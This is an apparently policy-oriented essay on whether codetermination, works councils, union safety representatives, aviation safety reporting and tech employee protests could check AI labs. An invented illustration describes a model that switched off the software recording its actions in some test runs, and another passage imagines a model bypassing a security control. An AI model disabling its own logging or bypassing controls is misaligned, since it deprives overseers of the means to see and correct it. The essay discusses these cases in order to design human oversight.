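*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews these and other studies and puts the effect of employee representation on wages at between zero and 1.5%. It also examines national reforms in Western Europe between 1960 and 2015 and finds no effect on wages, economic output or strikes. These findings are evidence against predictions that employee directors would either ruin companies or transform working life.

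One explanation is that employees have little power on these boards. They hold a minority of seats or lose the tie-break, and in surveys most employee representatives say they lack real power over decisions. If so, a law that gave them more power would have larger effects. The best test would be the coal and steel industries, where shareholders alone cannot outvote the employee side. An older study by the economist Jan Svejnar estimated that the 1951 law raised average wages there by 6%, well above the estimates for boards where employees have less power. But Svejnar had only industry-wide averages, so something else that happened in coal and steel could explain the rise.

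The review also considers whether European companies listen to employees when the law doesn't require it. In a 2013 survey of European managers, about half of those at companies without formal representation said employees had been directly involved in the most important recent decision. At companies with formal representatives, 60% said the representatives had been involved. The gap is small, though managers may define involvement loosely.

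Strong unions and industry-wide wage agreements may also leave employee directors with little to add, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the German study, Jäger and colleagues found that employee directors had no larger effect on wages in industries where fewer companies had such agreements.

The explanation matters for AI labs. If European companies already listen to their staff, employee directors might change more at an American lab where managers do not. If the rights themselves are weak, a lab could adopt the same arrangement and change little. The second explanation seems to fit the voting rules better, at least on questions where shareholders are united.

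None of these studies tested whether employee directors protect people outside the company. Fulton cites research in which companies with employee board members paid their top managers less and came through the 2008 financial crisis better, but those are also benefits for the company and its staff. An AI lab could pay well, avoid layoffs and still release a dangerous product.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen is a hard test for employee directors because its own are unusually powerful. They hold ten of the 20 board seats. A special law, which the 1976 law leaves in force, requires a two-thirds majority of the board to build or move a factory, so the employee side can block either on its own. The state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder with two board seats, also wants to keep jobs in the region.

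On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while they ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen had sold cars with the software for years, about 11 million of them worldwide.

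Charles Elson, an American scholar of corporate governance, and two co-authors put much of the blame on the board. The Porsche and Piëch families (who controlled most of the votes), Lower Saxony and the employees each had their own interests to defend, and Elson and his co-authors argue that this left nobody well placed to supervise the managers. Some evidence supports this view. In April 2015, the board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to force out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The leading employee members backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned instead. Five days after the American accusation, the board's executive committee, which included the head of the works council, declared that Winterkorn had known nothing of the cheating. American prosecutors charged him in 2018 with conspiring to cover it up.

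Volkswagen managers had also corrupted employee representatives before. In the 2000s it emerged that they had paid Klaus Volkert, then head of the works council, nearly €2 million in secret bonuses and had funded trips with prostitutes. A German court sentenced him to prison in 2008.

The other reading is that the employee members could not stop a fraud they did not know about. Engineers and managers hid the software from regulators, and the shareholder members did not expose it either. Nor had Berthold Huber, a former leader of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, who became acting chair after Piëch resigned and held the post when the scandal broke. This kind of cheating also happens outside the German system. Fiat Chrysler's American company pleaded guilty in 2022 to misleading regulators about emissions from its diesel vehicles.

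The second reading explains the cause of the fraud more convincingly, but it offers little reassurance that employee directors would protect the public. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, so even a member who cared only about the company and its jobs had good reason to stop it. But only a few specialists on the staff knew about the software, and the information did not reach the board even though their colleagues sat on it. At an AI lab, the results of a worrying safety test might likewise stay within one team. An employee director would need a right to question that team directly, or a channel through which its members could report safely.

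Once the scandal was public, the employee representatives did defend the workers who had elected them. In 2016 they agreed to a plan to cut up to 30,000 jobs in return for a promise of no compulsory redundancies in Germany until 2025.

### Works councils and AI at work

A works council deals with a workplace rather than the company's overall strategy. Employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Fulton reports that only 9% of eligible private workplaces had one, but 87% of those with more than 500 employees did. The council must cooperate with the employer "in a spirit of mutual trust" and normally cannot negotiate pay, which is left to the unions.

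A works council's rights depend on the subject. On the company's economic plans, it can usually demand only to be informed and consulted, so the employer must explain a plan and hear the council's views but can then go ahead. The council has more say when a plan could harm employees. It can also object to some decisions about individual staff, and the employer may then have to go to a labour court. On some matters the employer needs the council's agreement, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides.

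Section 87 of the *Works Constitution Act* (2001) puts technology for monitoring employees in this strongest category. German courts apply the rule to any technology capable of recording what individual employees do, including much ordinary software, even if the employer doesn't intend to spy on them. For example, if an employer wants to introduce an AI assistant that logs each person's questions, the council can insist on limits to who sees the logs and how long the company keeps them.

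Since June 2021 the council has also been able to get expert help with AI more easily. Previously, it had to show that it needed an outside expert before the employer had to pay for one. The law now treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, although the council and the employer must still agree on the person and the fee. The same reform made clear that employers must tell the council about plans to use AI in work processes. This is a rare case of a legislature providing, specifically for AI, the expert help that Ayres and Braithwaite thought essential.

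The right to withhold consent has limits, as the Hamburg labour court showed on 16 January 2024. A company had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through a web browser and had published guidelines for its use. Its group works council asked the court to make the company block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines until the two sides reached an agreement. The court refused. Employees used private accounts, so the company could not see what they typed or use ChatGPT to monitor them. The browser could record their activity, but the council had already signed an agreement about that. The court also treated the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer can give without the council's consent.

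The decision depended on who controlled the accounts. The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had bought licences that let administrators see each person's use.

Later rulings have been more favourable to employee bodies. In July 2024 Germany's Federal Labour Court considered headsets that let managers in a chain of shops listen to staff talking. The system recorded nothing, but the court held that live listening was enough to require a works council's consent. Because the chain ran the system centrally, that right belonged to the company-wide council rather than the individual shop's council. In France, a court in Nanterre ordered a company in February 2025 to suspend several AI tools because it had begun using them before its staff committee had finished its consultation. The company argued that these were only trials. The ruling gave the committee time to be heard,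 but French staff committees cannot veto such tools.

### Could this work at an AI lab?

None of the leading American labs appears to have a director elected by its employees, although the labs are large enough to meet European thresholds for board representation. The roughly 1,000 Google DeepMind staff whom the British unions want to represent would be entitled to a third of the board seats under the German rules if they worked in Germany for a German company. They would also exceed Finland's threshold of 150 employees.

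OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with most of their staff in the United States, but both have chosen Munich for a German office. If either employed more than 500 people there through a German company, those employees could elect a third of that company's supervisory board. That board would oversee only the German subsidiary, and managers in San Francisco would still decide which models to train and release.

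A lab that did move its headquarters to Germany would have some ways to avoid the rules. The 1976 and 2004 laws both exempt companies that "directly and essentially" pursue scientific aims. The exemption probably suits a pure research institute better than a business that sells subscriptions to millions of people, but a lab's lawyers would probably try to claim it. A young company can also convert into a European Company, a legal form available across the EU, before it reaches a threshold. As it grows, it can then generally keep the smaller employee share of board seats, or none at all.

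A works council is more realistic, since five permanent employees in the Munich office would be enough. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have one. The French lab Mistral, however, must hold elections for a staff committee, because French law requires this of companies with 11 or more employees.

A German works council's say over monitoring technology could reach further at an AI lab than at other companies. Labs usually give new models to their own staff before releasing them, and a coding model that logs each engineer's work would need the council's agreement in a German office. A council that can delay an internal tool may be able to ask for something in return for its agreement, such as a briefing on the tool's safety tests. But the right exists to protect employees from surveillance, so a conciliation committee would have no obvious reason to block a model that respected the engineers'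 privacy but could help someone make a weapon. The council would also have no say over offices outside Germany or over the model's sale to customers.

Most data workers would have no vote. German law lets agency workers vote for a works council once they have been at a workplace for three months, but someone who labels images for a contractor in Nairobi is neither at the lab's workplace nor on its payroll.

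### Who elects the labs' boards?

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the main business and can remove them. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors. Employees can own shares in the business, but they do not elect either board. They swayed OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board, while other shareholders elect the rest. The trustees choose new trustees after consulting the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change these arrangements without the trustees' consent. This is a safeguard in case the Trust performs badly, but shareholders could also use it to remove a Trust that did its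 job well and constrained them. Employees as such have no vote for the trustees.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shareholders elect its board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus already accept that people other than investors should choose directors. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are meant to represent the public, and their independence from the staff may be an advantage if employees would vote with the value of their shares in mind. But outside trustees depend heavily on what managers tell them. An employee director would know which teams to ask and might hear rumours from colleagues, although the Volkswagen case shows that even a well-connected employee representative can miss a lot.

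### Proposals for the United States

Two bills from 2018, neither of which became law, would have put employee directors on the boards of large American companies. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would have let employees elect a third of the directors of every company listed on a stock exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have given employees two fifths of the seats at companies with more than $1 billion in annual receipts, whether or not they were listed.

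Warren's bill would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, while Baldwin's would cover a lab only once it had sold shares to the public. Both would give employees only a minority of board seats. Jäger and colleagues reason in their review that if weak powers explain the small effects in Europe, these bills would have small effects too.

Warren's bill could also weaken labs' existing arrangements. Employees would elect four directors on a ten-member board, so Anthropic's Trust would need all six remaining seats to keep its majority, leaving none for investors. Employees and the Trust might vote together on safety, but they could easily differ over a delay that cost the staff money.

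Opponents of such bills, like critics of the German system, argue that employee directors slow decisions and deter investors, who expect employees to take part of the return on new equipment. Evidence from Germany and Finland counts against them on investment and productivity. A better objection is that European employee directors rely on institutions that most American companies lack. German unions nominate candidates, train board members and supply some of them. Without a union, a lab's managers might organise the election and brief the winners. American labour law also forbids employers to set up or support many kinds of staff committee, which makes a German-style works council harder to copy than a board seat.

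A lab could add employee directors without waiting for Congress to act. Chrysler put the president of the car workers' union, Douglas Fraser, on its board in 1980, when it needed pay concessions to avoid bankruptcy. American company law lets a company give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic's Trust relies on this rule, and a lab could use it to create a class of shares for its staff. The influence of employee directors would depend on their number, their independence and their access to information. Managers would have little to fear from one employee director who depended on them for promotion and received only the papers they chose to share. Two directors with a union's backing and access to the safety teams would be harder to ignore, though the rest of the board could still outvote them.

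## What do union safety representatives do, and do they make work safer?

Safety representatives have no vote on how managers run the company, but the law lets them inspect the workplace, read documents and question colleagues in private. Volkswagen's employee directors, by contrast, had plenty of votes but did not know about the software in the company's cars. In some countries, safety representatives can also stop a dangerous job until a government inspector arrives. These powers make them the closest existing thing to tripartism, in which a third party shares some of the regulator's powers.

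### Britain: the right to look

The British system grew out of a 1972 report by a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board. The committee found nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations on safety at work, and worried that so many rules led people to treat safety as the inspector's job. Robens wanted employers and workers to take more responsibility. He recommended that employers be legally required to consult their staff, but free to choose how.

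The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 provided for safety representatives appointed by unions, and *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* set out their powers, which took effect in October 1978. A union can appoint representatives wherever the employer recognises it. Representatives can investigate hazards, accidents and colleagues' complaints, and copy safety documents that the law requires the employer to keep. They get paid time off for the work and for training. The TUC, the federation of British unions, also lists rights to inspect the workplace at least every three months and to be consulted on new technology. The regulations give representatives powers but impose no duties on them, so a representative who misses a hazard has not broken the law.

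Suppose a safety representative in a factory thinks a new conveyor could trap people's hands. She can inspect it without waiting the usual three months between inspections, because the new machinery has changed the working conditions. She can also read the risk assessment, talk to the operators without a manager listening, and write to the employer. But she cannot order anyone to switch the conveyor off. If the employer disagrees with her, she can call in the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, whose inspectors have that power.

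All this depends on the employer recognising a union. If it doesn't, regulations from 1996 let it consult staff individually instead of through representatives. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, expected little from individual consultation because it happens "at the whim of management". Google DeepMind's London staff will be in this weaker position unless their unions win recognition.

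### Sweden and Australia: the power to stop

Swedish workplaces with at least five employees have safety representatives, whom the union normally appoints. A representative who sees an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health must first raise it with the employer. If that fails, the representative can stop the work until the Swedish Work Environment Authority makes a decision. The representative is not liable for the cost of the stoppage, even if the Authority lets the work resume. For less urgent problems, the representative can make a written demand and take it to the Authority if the employer does not respond adequately.

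Small firms often have nobody willing to do the job, so Swedish unions can appoint regional representatives to cover many workplaces. They can enter workplaces that have at least one union member and no safety committee. The state pays part of the cost. Regional representatives do not work for the firms they inspect, so they are more independent than an employee could be.

In Australia, workers elect health and safety representatives whether or not they belong to a union. Most of the country follows a model law from 2011, under which a trained representative can issue a provisional improvement notice. The procedure has five steps:

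1. The representative consults the employer about the suspected breach.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the representative issues a written notice that names the legal provision, explains the breach and gives a deadline at least eight days away.
3. The employer can accept the notice and fix the problem. Ignoring the notice is an offence.
4. An employer who disputes the notice has seven days to ask the regulator for a review, which suspends the notice.
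5. An inspector visits and confirms, changes or cancels the notice. If the inspector confirms it, it has the same force as an inspector's own order.

The Australian representative can therefore force a decision but not make it. This limits the damage an overzealous representative can do, since an inspector will cancel a bad notice. It also constrains a captured regulator, which has to put its decision on record. The main weakness is that the disputed practice can continue until the decision is made. Australian representatives also have a separate power, much like the Swedish one, to stop work that exposes colleagues to a serious and immediate risk.

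### The United States: walking round with the inspector

American law has no general system of safety representatives, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a representative of the employees accompany an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Employers and unions have long argued over whether that person can be an outsider, such as a union official at a site with no union.

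OSHA said in a 2013 letter that employees could choose an outsider to accompany its inspectors, and a small-business group sued in 2016. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the agency dropped its defence and rescinded the policy under the first Trump administration. OSHA later issued a formal rule, *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process* (2024), which lets employees choose an outsider if the inspector agrees that the person is reasonably necessary for a thorough inspection, perhaps because they know the machinery or speak the workers' language.

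Business groups have asked a federal court in Texas to strike down this rule too. In their complaint, posted online by the National Association of Manufacturers, they argue that OSHA had limited the right to employees for half a century. Industry has also pressed the second Trump administration to rescind the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit*. The rule was still in effect in February 2026, when California proposed a matching one that would explicitly allow third parties (Sidley, *Walk Like a CSHO*, 2026). California runs its own inspectorate, and its rules must be at least as effective as the federal ones (JD Supra, *Cal/OSHA Proposes a New ‘Walkaround Rule’*).

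American unions can win stronger powers by contract. The United Mine Workers' agreement with coal companies lets the union's safety committees shut down hazardous sections of a mine (Morantz 2013, *Coal Mine Safety*). A union at an AI lab could ask for a similar power without waiting for a new law.

### Do unions bring in more inspectors?

*Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991) used inspection records from 1985 to compare American factories with and without unions. The union factories were much more likely to be inspected and to have a worker accompany the inspector, and the violations and penalties that followed also differed. But the unions might not have caused the extra inspections, since dangerous factories may attract both unions and inspectors.

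Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, got round this problem by comparing workplaces that narrowly voted for a union with ones that narrowly voted against. American workers usually form a union by voting for one, and a workplace where 51% vote in favour is probably much like one where 49% do, except that only the first gets a union. The union therefore probably caused any later difference between the two. The study used records of 31,052 workplaces that held votes between 1985 and 2009.

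A narrow union win led to about 7.2 more inspections a year for every 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of about 30 in the sample. It also made a union representative 27 percentage points more likely to attend an inspection. Before the votes, union representatives attended about 2% of inspections. Workers without a union had the same legal right to send someone but hardly ever used it.

The extra inspections all came from complaints rather than from OSHA's own schedule. Inspectors were just as likely to find a violation at the newly unionised workplaces, so the additional complaints do not seem to have been frivolous. The effect on employers' costs was small. Extra penalties averaged $139 a year per workplace, and that estimate was statistically uncertain.

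One weakness of the method is that the number of elections jumps suspiciously at the 50% line, perhaps because employers or unions fought over the count in close votes. Sojourner and Yang therefore also accounted for each workplace's record before its election, and the results held up. They seem good evidence that unions get safety law enforced more often, but more enforcement doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

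### Do fewer workers get hurt?

The British government's safety commission once said that union representatives and safety committees cut injuries by more than half, citing a 1995 paper by Reilly, Paci and Holl. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* analysed a 1990 survey of manufacturing workplaces. It estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where there was a safety committee and unions chose all its employee members.

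The study did not fully support that. Workplaces whose committees had no union appointees had 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers, almost as large a reduction, so having a committee might matter more than who chose its members. The researchers also had data from only 432 workplaces, which they sorted by 42 characteristics, and some industries had only a handful of cases.

When Nichols and colleagues repeated the analysis, most of the effect disappeared. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 4.5 with a fully union-appointed committee, a difference that could easily be chance. Their results from a later survey were inconsistent. One version, which tried to allow for the possibility that injuries lead workers to organise, estimated that joint arrangements of any kind reduced injuries from 36 to 26 per 1,000. They concluded only that safety should not be left to management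 alone.

### Why a safer workplace can report more injuries

Two biases can make unions look worse for safety than they are. Selection bias arises if workers in dangerous jobs are more eager to join a union, since union workplaces would then have more injuries even if the union prevented some of them. Reporting bias arises because workers without a union may not report a bad back for fear of annoying the boss, while union members may know how to file a claim and feel safe doing so. Some union members may also exaggerate their injuries.

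Suppose a mine has 100 minor injuries a year and miners report 50 of them. After a union arrives, minor injuries fall to 80, but miners now report 72. Official figures would show a 44% rise in minor injuries, although the real number fell by 20%.

Deaths are much harder to hide, so they offer a way to check for this. Morantz compared union and non-union mines among about 2,600 underground US coal mines between 1993 and 2010. She separated traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, from the rest, which include strains that build up over time. The results below account for mine size, location, mining method and other differences.

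| Measure | Union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% higher |
| All injuries | 15% higher |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% lower |
| Deaths | 65% lower |

Union mines compare better with non-union mines on injuries that are harder to hide, which is the pattern reporting bias would produce if union mines really were safer. Deaths are plausibly 29% to 83% lower in union mines, and traumatic injuries 14% to 32% lower. The range for deaths is wider because deaths are rare.

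Morantz could not rule out other explanations. Only about 6% of the mines gained or lost a union during the period, so she mostly compared different mines rather than the same mine before and after. Union miners were somewhat older and may have been more experienced. Earlier studies, covering the 1970s and 1980s, found either no benefit or more injuries at union mines, though they had worse data.

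More inspections do not fully explain the difference either. In *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?* (2011), Morantz found that union mines got longer and more frequent inspections than non-union mines, especially when the mines were small. The gap in serious injuries, however, was widest at large mines. Perhaps large mines have enough union members to run an active safety committee, which can find hazards without waiting for an inspector.

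Other industries give weaker results. *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2017) followed American factories before and after union elections. Where the union won, accidents serious enough to keep people off work or change their duties fell from 8.76 per 100 full-time workers in the election year to 5.67 five years later, but they fell similarly where the union lost. Employers may have improved safety to prevent another union drive, although injury rates in American manufacturing were falling anyway. The published version, *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (2022), compared narrow wins with narrow losses and found no detectable effect on the average accident rate, though it found some improvement among workplaces that were already fairly safe.

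Unions probably made coal mining less deadly, but nobody has shown that they reliably reduce injuries elsewhere. They may improve safety more in mines because the hazards are obvious and lethal, the union is experienced and its committees can stop work. The evidence also concerns unions as a whole, so we can't tell how much of any effect comes from safety representatives.

### A three-party scheme for public safety

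The US Aviation Safety Action Program is more relevant to AI labs in one respect, because an airline's mistakes can kill its customers. Under the program, an airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and usually a union agree to review safety reports through a committee with one member from each. Pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and other staff voluntarily report hazards and errors, including their own.

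The committee first decides whether to accept a report into the scheme. If it does, the employee who made the report is generally protected from FAA penalties and from discipline by the airline. The scheme excludes deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, drug or alcohol use and false reports. The committee can ask the employee to retrain and can recommend that the airline change its procedures. All three members must be able to accept a decision, but if they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides.

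Suppose three pilots separately report that they nearly lined up with the wrong runway at the same airport. Each incident on its own looks like one pilot's mistake, and none left any damage for an inspector to find. The committee sees all three reports and can work out that the airport chart is confusing. Without the union on the committee, pilots might not admit such mistakes to an airline and a regulator that could end their careers.

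The scheme is fragile because it rests on an agreement that any party can leave. American Airlines and its pilots' union let theirs lapse in 2008 after a dispute over discipline, though they later revived it. Federal rules also keep the reports largely confidential, so passengers cannot check what the committee did with them. The number of accidents the scheme has prevented is hard to estimate, because airlines were also improving their training and equipment over the same years.

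An AI lab could copy much of this. Engineers might report that a model had bypassed a security control, or that a team had skipped a test to meet a deadline, and a committee of managers, staff and a regulator could look for patterns in the reports. This would help the regulator learn about problems, but it would not let staff stop anything.

### An illustration: representatives object to a new model

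The following case is invented. It assumes that a legislature has given elected representatives at AI labs a mix of the British, Swedish and Australian powers, extended those powers to cover dangers to the public, and set up an AI inspectorate. No country appears to have done this.

A lab in London plans to let a new model work on its own training code. Customers will not have access to the model for months. Because the lab must consult on new technology, it tells its four safety representatives two weeks in advance.

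The representatives ask for the test results, the lab's safety policy and a list of the systems the model will be able to change. They learn that in 3 of 200 test runs the model switched off the software that records its actions. The policy requires staff to explain any such behaviour before the model gets access to training systems. In private interviews, two members of the testing team say they had asked for more time.

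The representatives raise this with the manager who approved the plan. The manager replies that a fault in the test probably caused all three cases. The representatives are not satisfied, so they send the manager a written notice, with copies to the board and the inspectorate. In it, they quote the relevant line of the policy and ask the lab to explain the three cases and repeat the tests.

The lab disputes the notice and asks for a review. Under the Australian procedure, this would suspend the notice, and the model could start work before the inspector arrived. The representatives decide that waiting is too risky, because a model that hides its actions could alter the training code in ways that are hard to find later. They instead use the Swedish power to order an immediate stop.

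The order stops only the model's access to training systems. Researchers can keep testing it in a sealed environment, engineers can keep using the previous model, and customers notice nothing. A narrow order disrupts the lab less than a general shutdown and is easier to defend to an inspector.

An inspector arrives within three days, reads the same documents and questions both sides. She can lift, confirm or change the order. She decides that the model may suggest code for humans to check, but may not access the training systems until the lab has repeated the tests. The lab can appeal. The representatives have no further role. They have won a short delay and a decision by someone who does not work for the lab.

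### Where the analogy fails

The factory workers who elect a safety representative are themselves at risk of being injured by the machinery. A dangerous AI model mostly threatens people outside the lab, while the lab's staff may gain from releasing it quickly. Existing laws mainly empower safety representatives to protect workers. Swedish representatives can stop work that endangers an employee, and Australian ones can act only on matters that affect the workers they represent. Britain's 1974 Act requires employers to protect outsiders from the risks of their business, but it gives safety representatives no role in enforcing that duty.

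Workers who know about a hazard can also use it to bargain for higher pay instead of a safer workplace, as Morantz points out in *The Elusive Union Safety Effect*. A miner might reasonably accept that trade, but the public gets nothing if an AI lab's staff accept a bonus for tolerating a risky model.

The limited evidence on how unions affect people outside the workplace is mixed. Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, compared American industrial sites where unions narrowly won or lost elections. Unionised sites recycled, treated or burned for energy a smaller share of their toxic waste. Handling waste is dangerous, so a union could protect its members by discouraging this work, even though it benefits the neighbours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the interests of workers and the public coincided, since a worker who avoids infection cannot pass it on. Equitable Growth's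 *Unions in the United States improve worker safety and lower health inequality* (2022) reports that unions reduced the spread of the virus among both groups. Pilots similarly share an interest in safety with their passengers, because they are on the same plane. Researchers at AI labs are less directly exposed to most of the harm a model might do.

The second difficulty is that nobody has agreed how safe a model must be. An Australian representative has to name the legal provision the employer is breaking, and an inspector can measure whether a machine guard leaves a gap wide enough for a hand. The representatives in the illustration could quote a clear sentence from the lab's own policy. If such sentences gave staff the power to stop work, managers would have a reason to write vaguer ones. A legislature could require labs to set specific limits and get the regulator to approve them, but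 experts would still disagree about whether three odd results in 200 tests were a warning or a bug.

Even with a clear standard, secrecy would be a problem. Britain's 1977 regulations let an employer withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to safety, or would harm national security. A lab could try to use either exception to withhold details of a new model. In the United States, an employer can require that any representative entering an area with trade secrets be an employee who works there or has permission to enter. A lab could therefore exclude the independent expert whom OSHA's 2024 rule was meant to let in.

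Representatives who did see the test results would be in the same position as German employees on company boards, whose coworkers cannot easily judge what they do in secret. The aviation committees can work with confidential reports partly because the FAA's member reads the same reports as the airline's and the union's members. A lab's representatives would need an inspector who sees everything they see, because neither the staff nor the public could check their work.

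## When have protests by tech employees changed what their companies do?

Employees who object to what an American technology company builds or sells usually cannot call in an inspector, as safety representatives can when an employer ignores them. They have relied instead on petitions, sit-ins, leaks and resignations. Their best-known success was the 2018 protest at Google against a Pentagon contract for Project Maven.

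### How Google staff ended a drone contract

The Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch, so it set up Project Maven to develop software to pick out objects in the footage. Google joined in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. The company later called its work "non-offensive", but the software could also have improved the targeting of drone strikes, as the New York Times pointed out in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

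Google kept the deal quiet. The Pentagon's contract was formally with another company, ECS Federal, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes managers discussing what would happen if the deal became public. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned that it would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, expected it to "eventually get out" and suggested that Google announce it first, but Google did not. An internal email about the project leaked, according to Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military*, and the technology site Gizmodo broke the story in March 2018.

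Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,000 signatures in early April, and the total later passed 4,000, or roughly one in 20 of the about 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned, according to Fortune (2018), which cited Gizmodo.

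Managers first tried to play the project down. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the budget of the whole programme. Black also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plans to move its computing to the cloud. The main contract for that move, JEDI, was worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

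On 1 June Greene told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). She also said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Her explanation doesn't show how much of the damage came from staff and how much from the press. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company let it run to its end in March 2019.

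### A promise that lasted under seven years

Google published a set of AI principles a week after Greene's announcement. It listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies mainly intended to injure people or to help others do so directly;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
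- technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

Google's new rules were narrower than the ban on warfare technology that employees had wanted. In the same document, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether Maven would have broken the rules, since software that labels objects in a video has many uses and Google had always maintained that this one was harmless.

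The principles did affect at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

The protest changed Google's business but at most delayed the Pentagon's plans, since Maven continued without Google. Amazon had competed for the original work, and according to the leaked emails, its cloud division was already running some Maven-related computing. Palantir, a data-analysis company with few reservations about military work, became a leading contractor and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

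Google gradually returned to military work. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and later supplied its Gemini models for use by three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. On 4 February 2025 it removed its list of things it would not do, which had included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate to support national security.

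Google's pledge was company policy, so managers could change it whenever they liked. Employees had no contract that mentioned it and no arbitrator to complain to. A Hollywood studio, by contrast, can't drop an AI rule in its union contract until the contract expires, and then has to bargain over the change. Two employees who organised against another Google project in 2018, a censored search engine for China, had foreseen the problem, writing that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

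### Sit-ins over work for Israel

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion deal, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees at both companies objected early on, and the protests grew during the war in Gaza. On 16 April 2024 Google employees staged sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including one in the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week. The organisers put the total at about 50. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in the disruption, but the organisers said some were bystanders.

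The Nimbus contract ruled out what the protesters were asking for. It prevents either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google could leave Maven by letting a short contract run out, but to leave Nimbus it would have had to break a long one or persuade Israel to release it. Google also disputes the protesters' account of the work, saying it is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads "relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

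Microsoft's employees had more success. No Azure for Apartheid, a group named after Microsoft's cloud service, began petitioning the company in 2024 to end its business with the Israeli military. Its members interrupted company events and in August 2025 occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of them. The company had said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

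Then The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft opened a new review and found support for parts of the story. On 25 September it cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, but continued the rest of its Israeli business.

Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and did not credit the protesters. The company had rejected their demands for more than a year but changed its mind within weeks of the story, so the reporting looks like the more immediate cause. But the protests may have made the story harder for the company to ignore, and reporters who cover secret contracts often depend on sources inside the companies. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

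### Amazon's employees ask for a say

In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter warning that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth". They did not give their names (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They had reason to be nervous, since Amazon had announced 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before.

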